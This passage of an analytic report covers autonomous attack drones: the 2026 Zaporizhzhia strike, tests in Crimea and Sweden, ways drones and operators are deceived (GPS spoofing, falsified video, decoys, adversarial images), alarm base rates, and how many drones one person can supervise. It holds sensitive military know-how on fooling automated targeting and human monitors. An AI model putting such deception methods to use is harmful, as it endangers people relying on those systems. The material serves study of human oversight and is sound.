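The military case for letting a drone search for its target is that targets move. A truck photographed at 9:00 may have left by 9:20, but a drone that can search doesn't need its new location. The drone also needs no link at any point, so it can stay radio-silent. Zakharchenko (2026), in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia*, warns that conventional drone detectors may not give early warning of such drones.

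Some weapons have worked like this for decades. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. However, a working radar can be detected by the signal it emits, and "radar" describes a far narrower class of targets than "truck".

With broad descriptions, the area matters as much as the software. Say that software detects 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for them. In an area with 2 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles, it will on average make 1.8 correct detections and 1 false one:

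false share = 1 ÷ (1.8 + 1) = 36%

In an area with no civilian vehicles, the same software makes no mistakes of this kind. The person who draws the area therefore has much control over the result, but only if they know who is in it, and only until a civilian drives in. Decoys would cause further errors.

UNITED24 Media retells an account of such an attack that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, gave to *New Scientist*. He described ten quadcopters flying at Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later sent other drones to look and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. This is one man's account, and the inspection could show only what the drones hit, not what else they nearly attacked.

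### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing attack drones that Russia produces in large numbers, approached a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One failed to get round a nearby apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

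Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators told The New York Times that no one was flying the drone. They said people had programmed it to fly to that petrol station and that, once it was near, onboard software was to pick the exact point to hit, probably propane tanks. Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

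The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the newspaper showed the chipmaker Nvidia photographs of the recovered computers. Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orin modules, which are made for civilian robots and cameras and cost a few hundred dollars. The company denied selling them in Russia but said resellers offer them widely.

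The physical finds and the conclusions that investigators drew from them do not carry the same weight:

| What investigators reported finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody steered the drones by radio | A drone on a cable would also need no control antenna |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin module | The drone could process pictures on board | What the software did on this flight |
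| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could keep to a planned course by comparing pictures | Whether it also chose a target |
| Code listing types of object to recognise and attack | Someone had prepared such drones to select targets | Whether this drone had selected one before it crashed |
| An impact on a wall near the petrol station | The drone missed | What it was aiming at |

The evidence is strong that nobody could intervene after launch, but weaker on the final choice of target, because the drone crashed before it reached one. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* says that air-defence commanders first supposed the drones were autonomous because they had no antennas and carried Nvidia modules, and that further investigation confirmed it. The article describes propane cylinders as only the probable target.

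Accounts also differ on which drones the readable code came from. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. Meduza cites officials who said that the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions modules from both this attack and intact test drones. If the code came only from the intact drones, investigators were assuming that the drone that killed three people ran the same software. Reporters photographed modules in two drones that had failed to detonate, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article.

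Nearly all the published accounts repeat that one investigation, so they add little independent evidence. Its main witnesses were Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons and the Western parts inside them. But Zakharchenko reported on 3 July, before the strike, that Russia was already deploying autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in the region, and Meduza notes that Ukraine had by then found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Nvidia, a source outside Ukraine, confirmed the hardware. The overall account is probably right, though the choice of the propane tanks is its least certain part.

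The label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) fits the flight better than the attack, because people chose the petrol station as the target. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up fuel at a civilian site in a city. A pilot with a good link might have steered around the apartment building, but perhaps only to hit the station. Human control would have made it possible to call off the attack, but that helps only if the person in control wants to.

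Human control over this drone ended at launch because it had no control antenna. Its normal way of flying would be a fallback on another vehicle. Nobody had to decide that the jamming was bad enough to let the software take over, and nobody could have recalled the drone on learning that people were sheltering near the station. If the table for the hypothetical strike drone were adapted for this one, it would have no columns for a good or an intermittent link.

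The launch crew probably learned little from the drone either, because it transmitted nothing. To find out what it hit, they would have needed another drone, a spotter or the news. The attacks came in waves, so in principle people could have used the results of one wave to change or cancel the next.

### Tests in Crimea and Sweden

Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, according to statements by Fedorov that Meduza cites. Meduza adds that nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks, but this offers little reassurance because Ukraine would have trouble counting casualties on territory it doesn't hold. The tests also seem to conflict with the defence ministry's ban on fully autonomous targeting, though a person may verify the targets or tests may be exempt. Until Ukraine publishes more, outsiders can't tell which decisions operators still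 make.

Reports on a Swedish trial describe more clearly what people did beforehand. In January 2026 a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a test range using software from Scaleout Systems. The software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and flew the drone to it. The drone then dropped an explosive charge. InternetUA, retelling a TechRadar report, says that people defined the mission and its limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

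The people running this trial controlled the result well, partly because they controlled the range. They could make sure the limits contained only things they were willing to hit, which a commander near a town usually can't do. If the software had chosen a different vehicle on the range, the consequences would have been small. The ranking also relied on someone deciding in advance what makes one vehicle more valuable than another.

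InternetUA presents the trial as proof that a small drone can find, rank and attack targets without a data link. The software may not have needed the link, but it stayed up throughout, and the pilot was ready to take over. The trial therefore tested on-the-loop supervision in which the operator chose not to act. To find out how the drone behaves when nobody can stop it, the team would have to cut the link during a flight, preferably just after an unexpected vehicle had entered the range.

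## Recognising false data from an adversary

An outage usually shows on the operator's screen, but deception does not. The map keeps updating, the video runs smoothly, and the operator keeps giving orders based on false data. For example, false satellite signals could make a drone report that it is over an empty field when it is over a village. Every command would still get through, including the command to release a bomb, and no warning would prompt the operator to intervene.

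The best-known precedent is from industry. Stuxnet, the sabotage software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, replayed normal readings to the plant's operators, giving them no reason to step in. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes this as an attack on the operators' trust in their own display.

An adversary can falsify the data, as Stuxnet did, or put something false in front of the camera. Encryption and authentication can protect a data link from forged messages, but they don't help an operator detect a decoy tank made of plywood, because the video of it is genuine.

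### False position signals

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach a receiver, and a stronger false signal can take their place. The operator then sees the drone's symbol in the wrong place on the map. If the autopilot steers by the same false position, it corrects an error that doesn't exist, so the drone drifts off its planned route while its symbol stays on it.

University researchers have shown that GPS spoofing works on civilian equipment. In *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026), the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab recalls leading a superyacht a mile off course and making an $80,000 drone plummet. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, explains that in the drone test, a signal from half a mile away made the drone's receiver report that it was climbing, so the drone descended. Outside tests, spoofing has interfered with the missions of US border-protection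 drones near Mexico, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026).

The most useful independent cue is the camera, which shows the ground actually below the drone, whatever position the receiver reports. If the map shows a river and the video shows a housing estate, one of them is wrong. The drone's motion sensors offer another check because they measure turns and accelerations without an outside signal. According to the survey, however, their estimates drift over time, and camera methods need recognisable features below. A slowly growing error can therefore look like ordinary drift, and the camera offers no check over open sea.

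More autonomy can make it harder or easier to notice that the camera picture does not match the drone's reported position. A pilot steering by video sees the terrain all the time, while someone supervising six drones on a map may not open a camera view for minutes. If a drone sends only its position to save bandwidth, the supervisor has no picture to compare. But software can compare the camera picture with a stored map continuously, which no person can do. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, says in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that the company uses such matching for the final correction towards a target, and that a person should still make the final decision. Terekh sells these weapons, so her account is good evidence of how Fire Point describes its design but weaker evidence of how well the matching works. An operator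 who sees only the result of the match cannot check it against the terrain, so a designer who wants to keep that check has to show the picture too.

### The RQ-170 over Iran

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealthy CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's links to its American operators, which put it into an autopilot mode that relied on satellite positioning alone. The engineer said false signals then brought it down in Iran. US officials at the time blamed a malfunction.

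The light damage fits a drone that tried to land in the wrong place, but a drone that failed and glided down might look similar. The Texas tests, often cited in support of the Iranian account, show that someone can mislead a receiver that uses civilian signals. The military has authenticated signals that are much harder to imitate, and it is not publicly known whether the RQ-170 was using them when it came down. Some later papers on drone security report the spoofing as fact. Spoofing is possible, but one engineer's claim on behalf of the side that gained from it doesn't establish that it happened.

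Even if the engineer was right, the case is a poor example of an operator being deceived. The crew would have seen that the link was lost, and the false position would have misled the autopilot after they had lost contact. Anyone approving a drone that returns home when it loses its link should ask how it finds home if satellite positions are false, because the crew can no longer compare the camera image with the map.

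### Testing whether operators can spot a hijacked drone

Mary Cummings, Miroslav Pajic and colleagues at Duke University tested the camera check with 36 people aged 19 to 34. Each participant supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. The drones flew themselves, but participants rerouted them around hazards and counted the road junctions in each drone's video when it reached its target.

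Occasionally, a simulated attack turned a drone 30 to 60 degrees off course while the map showed the false position. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Each participant received 15 warnings, seven of which were false. Participants could compare the drone's camera view with the map, then either dismiss the warning or take over the drone and send it home.

Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. In 65% of the sessions, they made at least about four in five judgements correctly, although their only training for the task was a tutorial and a practice session. Twelve participants lost at least one drone. The published share is 17%, which would fit 12 of the 72 sessions, but 12 of the 36 participants is a third.

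Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, break down 641 checks by what people looked at:

| What people compared | Share of checks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes in terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as a distinctive building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, modelled the order of operators' actions and found two main strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right answer. Giving operators a distinctive place to look at may therefore help more than drilling them in one routine.

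Doubling the number of drones from three to six did not significantly change how well people detected attacks or how accurately they counted junctions. Only the damage from flying through hazards differed, averaging 9.6 with three drones and 31.4 with six. People seem to have kept up with the tasks that came with a prompt but paid less attention to rerouting drones around the hazards. Those who spent longer counting junctions tended to judge attacks less accurately.

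People who took longer over a check were more often wrong, probably because ambiguous scenes take longer and produce more mistakes. The researchers saw this as a point in favour of early detection, but hurrying an operator would not make an ambiguous scene clearer.

The 78% is the chance that someone confirms an attack after a warning identifies which drone to examine. It doesn't measure how often they would notice an attack without a warning, which is harder. A turn of 30 degrees or more is also easy to see. Elfar and colleagues note that a careful attacker can add small errors that automatic monitors don't catch. To make a person's check more useful against such attacks, their software plans a route and a time for each check so that the drone's intended location looks different from the places where an attacker could have taken it.

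In a simulated mission, waiting longer before the first check lowered the accuracy that the plan could guarantee. The plan also needed more than four checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target under the worst possible attack. People then compared pictures from the ordinary and the safer routes. Those with enough time found places on the safer route harder to confuse. Those under tight time limits showed no significant preference, and some said they had not had time to look at both pictures, so the safer route may not help an operator who is short of time.

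### What newer studies add

No later study repeats the Duke experiment directly. The closest one with drone controls, *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Stutts, 2020), compared aviators, video gamers and people who were neither. Participants took significantly longer to respond to cyber events, and the last group did worse than the other two. Gaming experience had also helped in the Duke experiment.

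Unlike the Duke team, Stutts found that task load affected how accurately people responded to cyber events. The two results may not conflict, because the Duke team varied the number of drones, while Stutts varied whether people took part in the control loop or stood outside it. The Duke study alone does not establish that a busy operator detects attacks as well as an idle one.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna and falsified distances, headings and speeds with no alarm to warn them. The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres a second to cover more than 900 metres. Beginners took 52 seconds and the most advanced students 42.

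All the pilots seem to have suspected a failed instrument first. That was a reasonable guess, since instrument failure is more common than spoofing in a training aircraft, but it led some to start procedures for faults that did not exist. A few lost control of the simulated aircraft's speed or height. More experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure, which gave them a source of information outside the cockpit.

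These pilots sat in a cockpit with independent instruments, and the simulator could not falsify the moving map, so a pilot who looked at it in the first scenario could see the aircraft leaving its route. A drone operator may have fewer such cues. But the students had no air traffic controller to point out their mistake, and they knew a crash would hurt nobody. The 47 seconds is therefore a rough indication of how slowly suspicion can form and a poor basis for a design limit.

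### Why most alarms may be false

Spoofing was common in the Duke experiment, where slightly more than half of the warnings were real. On most flights it will be much rarer. Take a detector that checks a drone's position regularly, catches 90% of spoofing and raises a false alarm in 5% of checks on genuine signals. If spoofing is present in 0.5% of checks, then 20,000 checks turn out like this on average:

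| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal is false | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Signal is genuine | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 995) = 8.3%

Eleven alarms in twelve are false, even though the detector is correct about 95% of the time. Because the operator sees the alarms one at a time, dismissing them starts to look sensible after the first dozen or two. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 92% of the time but will miss every attack. Obeying every alarm means recalling 11 healthy drones for each one in trouble.

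Telling operators to take every alarm seriously won't change these numbers. A second check can, provided that its mistakes have different causes. If a second detector has the same error rates and operates independently, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 50 of the 995 false ones:

share of double alarms that are real = 81 ÷ (81 + 50) = 62%

The operator now has good reason to act, but the two checks together catch 81% of spoofing, where the first alone caught 90%. A person doing the second check at the Duke error rates would confirm about 70 real alarms and 159 false ones, so 31% of the confirmed alarms would be real. That is still a large improvement on 8%, but 30 of the 100 attacks would get past. Real operators might do worse than the Duke participants, since people who expect a false alarm may look less carefully.

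Requiring two alarms lets more attacks through, so it makes sense to match the response to the evidence. After one alarm, the operator could withhold any weapon release and open the camera, which has little downside. The operator could wait for a second alarm before turning the drone round.

Two satellite receivers on the same drone are a weak check on each other, because the same false signal can reach both. A person and a map-matching program using the same camera are a better pair, but both fail in fog. An explanation of an alarm is not a second check if it draws on the same data as the alarm. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) had people review drone intrusion alerts after the event using either a chat interface or a dashboard. The chat was easier to use, but its users showed less appropriate reliance on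 their own judgement. A fluent explanation of a false alarm could mislead an operator further.

The 8.3% figure also applies only to one set of conditions. Near a front line where spoofing affects one check in five, 82% of alarms from the same detector would be real. An operator who learned on quiet training flights to ignore the alarm would then mostly be ignoring real attacks.

### False and intercepted video

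Falsified video shows the operator a plausible scene that the camera is not recording, such as old footage of an empty road. Operators can use genuine video to detect a false position, so falsifying it undermines that check too. The operator can test the video by turning the drone's camera. If the view doesn't move as it should, the video may be a recording, though a slow link can look the same for a few seconds. A second drone or an observer on the ground gives a better check, because neither depends on the suspect link.

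An operator who steers a drone's camera tests the video with every movement, without meaning to, because a false picture may not move as commanded. More autonomy makes this check rarer, since an operator watching a drone search by itself may never send a command that would expose a false picture. The designer could restore the check by having the control station request small camera movements at unpredictable times and compare the video with the movements requested.

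When an enemy intercepts a drone's video, nothing changes on the operator's screen, and the operator's decisions may be correct on the information available. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS* discusses a man whom Israeli authorities accused of intercepting drone video, and quotes the writer David Axe's observation that there is no straightforward way to know when someone has done it. Signs of interception have to come from elsewhere, such as targets that repeatedly move off just before a strike. Keeping images on board the drone instead of transmitting them reduces what an eavesdropper can collect, but also what the operator can see.

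Forces that eavesdrop on enemy radio can also be deceived by it. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recounts making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers come out of a bunker there to look, along with what was apparently a prisoner. The Russians were right to check the message against a second source, but by checking in person they showed the Ukrainians who held the trench.

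### Decoys

A decoy can fool an operator even when the reported location is correct, the link is sound and the video shows what is there, so checking the equipment won't expose it. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* distinguishes physical deception, such as decoys and false positions, from technical deception, which imitates a target's radio emissions. A good decoy may combine both by placing a heater and a transmitter with a dummy vehicle.

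Operators can usually recognise a decoy by the lack of human activity around it. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Без права на ошибку* (2026), a report in a Russian state newspaper on a drone unit near the Dnipro, lists the signs of activity that the unit's operators look for: trodden paths, the heat trail of a generator, the glint of a tablet screen at night, a drone taking off. The newspaper has an incentive to present Russian crews as hard to fool, and it doesn't report how often they make mistakes. The cues are plausible, but most take time to see, since a path, for example, forms over days.

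Autonomy can take away the time a crew would have to spot a deception. A reconnaissance crew may watch a position for a week, but a drone that searches for targets by itself may have one pass and a few seconds of video. Software could in principle compare pictures from many days, and might do so more thoroughly than a person, but a cheap attack drone with a small computer and a list of vehicle types can't. Terminal guidance doesn't remove the benefit of long observation if the crew has studied the position before launch, because a person has already used that evidence.

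In November 2026, UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) reported that Russian forces were building false firing positions with mannequins to draw off Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. Miller (2026) covers the same mannequins in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*. These reports are fair evidence that Russian troops expect the software to confuse a dummy with a soldier, but they don't establish that it does, or how often.

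The people who know most about this tend to sell decoys or guidance systems. Maurin, who founded the decoy maker Fog Defence, acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin expects a new decoy to work best at first, until the other side has trained its software on confirmed examples. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses whether anyone can mislead AI guidance in an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules. A range trial with a mix of real and dummy vehicles, counted by someone who sells neither product, would be better evidence than either company's claims.

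Counting strikes on decoys wouldn't show how often operators are fooled either. The Russian unit knowingly attacks dummies to train new pilots, often with captured drones whose batteries are running low, so a destroyed dummy may not have fooled anyone. If an operator mistakes a motionless person for a mannequin, a trainee may attack that person for practice, and nobody will be looking for signs of surrender or injury.

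Aerial decoys can waste the defender's money as well as confuse its crews. Maurin describes unarmed Russian drones, priced below $10,000, that carry a radar reflector so that air-defence crews see a track much like that of an armed Shahed. A $500,000 missile fired at one costs at least 50 times as much as the decoy. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs $2,500, so a crew can afford to attack every track without having to tell decoys from armed drones, provided it has enough interceptors and no friendly aircraft are nearby.

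### Images that mislead object recognition

Computer-vision researchers have produced patterns that make software mislabel objects that people still recognise easily. The operator may then see a clear picture of a bus labelled "truck", or a picture of a truck with no label. The wrong label is easier to catch than the missing one because it draws the operator's eye to the object.

An operator who looks at the camera image without the software's markings can independently check whether an object is, for example, a bus. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in InternetUA's article that the software compares the image with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. The software will therefore often make different mistakes from a person, which makes the person a useful second check. However, a mannequin built to resemble a soldier may fool both.

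More autonomy removes evidence the operator could use to recognise false data. If the drone sends only its labels, or crops the video to the objects it has marked, the operator can no longer see what the software got wrong. After the link fails, no one sees the video. An operator who has the full video still needs to judge what it shows before reading the label, because someone who has already read "truck" is more likely to see one.

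## Setting how many vehicles and tasks one person supervises

An operator who judges each picture before reading the software's label takes longer on every target. The delay may matter very little when the operator supervises one drone, but with six, the other five go unsupervised in the meantime, and one of them may be about to attack.

### Layers of work

Supervising a drone involves several layers of work:

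- keeping the vehicle safe, which means clear of hills and other aircraft and with enough battery to get home
- running its sensors
- judging what they show, including whether something is a target
- coordinating it with other vehicles
- reporting to command and taking new orders.

Armed forces have usually divided these layers among several people. *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) describes a typical American crew of three for one drone: a mission commander, a vehicle operator and a payload operator who runs the sensors. The work is often uneven. When the drone is circling an area, the vehicle operator may have nothing to do while the payload operator moves the camera constantly. The crew stays the same size for every mission, largely in case of an emergency.

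Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) draw the layers as nested loops in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, with flying innermost, then navigation, then the mission. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, because a drone that has crashed cannot complete its mission. The researchers attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, a large American drone, to operators who attended to the wrong loop.

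Automating the flying is therefore the obvious place to start, but a commander will probably fill the time this frees. Suppose that in each hour a drone needs 40 minutes of steering and 10 minutes of judging what its camera shows, so an operator with one drone is busy for 50 minutes. If software takes over the steering and the commander gives the operator five drones, the operator is still busy for 50 minutes, but now spends all of them judging targets, which is harder than steering and has worse consequences when it goes wrong.

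Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems about the change from watching vehicles and sensors to watching the goals of several missions. They worried that existing control stations did not support even one vehicle well, and noted that an earlier attempt to have Predator crews control several aircraft had only limited success.

Moving between layers also takes time. An operator who is rerouting drone 2 when drone 5 finds a truck has to recall where drone 5 is, which way its camera points and what it was looking for. The operator may also have to mentally rotate the camera picture to match the map. If drone 5 is flying south with its camera facing forward, a truck on the left of the picture is to the east, on the right of a north-up map. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, cites research linking this mental rotation to displays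 that split the fleet across maps, camera feeds and panels of readings. As fleets grow, operators also have to switch more often between single drones and the whole mission, which can raise workload and weaken situation awareness.

Giving some of the layers to a colleague reduces switching but requires more communication. Sibley and colleagues cite research in which teams with flexible roles coped better with unplanned events but spent more time coordinating.

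### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise without performance falling below a set standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure of how much of a person's attention each robot takes up. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to bring the vehicle back up to standard.

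Suppose the operator has just finished with one drone. That drone will manage alone for NT seconds, during which the operator can attend to NT ÷ IT others. Adding the drone the operator started with gives

FO = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can operate unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. The operator spends 20 seconds on each of the other six and returns to the first drone just as it needs attention again.

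Either doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds or halving the interaction time to 10 seconds raises the fan-out to 13. A better display can therefore increase fan-out as much as a better autopilot. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, likewise attribute a robot's tolerance of neglect to both its autonomy and its interface.

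Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long robots stayed active and how many one person could run, then used the equation to calculate interaction effort from these two measurements.

Seven is also too many for a real operator, who would be busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone here takes 20 seconds out of every 140, so four drones keep the operator busy for 57% of the time and five for 71%. Four is therefore a more sensible limit than seven, even if nothing goes wrong. Sibley and colleagues cite a study in which operators performed best when moderately busy and worse when they had very little to do, so giving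 someone a single drone isn't necessarily safest.

### When vehicles have to wait

The formula assumes that the operator attends to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice the operator may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays together as waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4, and with 40 seconds it falls to 3. IT includes the time an operator needs to understand a drone's situation again after noticing its problem. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation.

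The revised formula is a rough correction. It counts the time a drone waits in a queue as time taken from the operator, although the operator is usually doing useful work on another drone. The waiting time is better understood as a penalty for leaving vehicles in a poor state. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can control.

Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate. A planner who measures a 20-second wait with three drones can't use that figure to justify adding a fourth, because the extra drone makes the queue longer. The planner would have to measure the wait again with four drones.

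Both versions assume that the vehicles are identical and work independently. When vehicles have to coordinate, the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box, which the operator must keep switching between to keep the box straight. If every drone might get in the way of every other, an operator has 6 pairs to keep apart with four drones and 28 with eight.

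### When several vehicles need help at once

The average wait is a useful measure only if requests for help are spread out. Suppose an operator supervises four drones, each of which needs 20 seconds of attention every 140 seconds. If the requests arrive at even intervals, no drone waits. But if a jammer weakens all four links and every drone needs a new route at the same time, the drones wait 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds. At 20 metres a second, the last one flies 1,200 metres before the operator gets to it.

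The four drones make about 100 requests in an hour. If requests coincide only once, when all four drones call together, the average wait for the hour is just 1.2 seconds, even though the last drone waits 60 seconds. A planner should therefore ask how long the last vehicle waits when they all call together.

Jamming also shortens NT, because drones near a jammer can't be left alone for as long, and lengthens IT, because each exchange takes longer over a poor link. If NT falls from 120 seconds to 60 and IT rises from 20 to 40, the fan-out is 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, even before counting any waiting. An operator who could manage four drones on a quiet day now has about two too many, and colleagues in the same area are probably overloaded too.

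Operators of automated road vehicles show a similar pattern. In *Introducing ROADS*, a 2025 comparison of ways to guide such vehicles past road works, operators left requests unattended for the shortest time when there was one and the longest when there were four. Operators also differed most with four requests, so a limit based on the average operator would be too high for some. How operators gave instructions also mattered, and one method did particularly badly once an operator had more than one vehicle.

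Losing drones may not relieve an operator as much as expected. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to report its colour and how hard the task felt. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to rate the task at least as hard as when the number had stayed the same. After changes of eight or more drones, this effect faded, but accuracy fell if the number had risen. The task involved only watching, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such watching. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an operator who has just lost two drones to jamming is immediately ready to take on two others.

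### A queue behind the drone with 8 seconds to spare

The operator of the drone 600 metres from its target had 8 seconds to spare, after allowing for the time needed to send the warning, judge it and return a veto. That calculation assumed the operator had no other tasks.

Suppose the operator is partway through a 20-second task with another drone and finishes it before looking at the warning. The warning is equally likely to arrive at any point in the task, so 60% of the time more than 8 seconds of the task will remain and the veto will come too late. If the operator is busy with such tasks for half the mission, 30% of all vetoes come too late, even though the link works perfectly and every judgement takes exactly 10 seconds.

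Dropping the other task at once is usually right, but it leaves the other drone with incomplete instructions. If the operator then spends even 5 seconds working out what the attacking drone is looking at, the margin falls to 3 seconds.

One person can supervise only one such attack at a time, however many drones they can supervise during a search. If two drones send warnings at the same moment, the operator spends 10 seconds judging one target before starting on the other. The other drone has only 8 seconds to spare, so it attacks before a veto can reach it. A commander could let an operator supervise six searching drones but allow only one to begin an attack until the operator has decided whether to veto it.

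The same queue does much less harm if each drone needs the operator's consent to attack, because a drone that has to wait circles or misses its chance instead.

### Experiments with a few drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions with 7 or 13 unexpected changes of plan. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Each participant used one of four displays: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline that recommended ways to avoid busy periods, or a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

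Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when several needed help at once, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that a drone needed help. Typically, the operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. These lapses made up 63% of total waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Total waiting time includes the time operators spent working on each problem.

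Adding waiting time reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest reduction when the software fired by itself. People whose software recommended changes did worst in the busy session because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the ranking is weak evidence. The difference between 35 and 264 seconds is more striking, although the lapses varied greatly in length, and it suggests that a planner who allows only for queues will miss most of the waiting.

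The experiment also measured time but not mistaken attacks. Letting software fire unless someone objects will nearly always shorten the wait, whether or not anyone checks the target.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier studies by the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively in each. In all the drone studies, software kept the vehicles in stable flight.

| What else the software did | Most vehicles per person |
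|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Helped with either navigation or the mission | 2 |
| Helped with both, usually with a person approving its proposals | 4 to 5 |
| Did all the navigation, leaving the person to set or approve goals | 8 to 12 |

The 12 were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly fast and don't come back, so a person has little to do beyond choosing where they go. The studies used simulators, and most judged performance by expert observation, so "effectively" may mean different things in different rows. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies done for other purposes. The table is good evidence that automating navigation raises the number of vehicles one person can supervise, but it doesn't establish a safe number for any particular crew.

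In one of the studies with four vehicles, operators kept up by checking less. They got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and with more automation they attacked more things that weren't targets. In a later model that included penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays, the best number of vehicles was two to four, and performance got significantly worse beyond about five.

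The pace of such experiments is another weakness. Sibley and colleagues observe that most give people six or seven tasks a minute, which yields plenty of data but doesn't resemble a mission with long quiet stretches. They wanted simulations that also include poor or missing communications. A crew limit taken from a busy experiment on a perfect network could be wrong for a quiet patrol, where tasks come less often, and for a jammed attack, where communications are worse.

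### One person and a hundred robots

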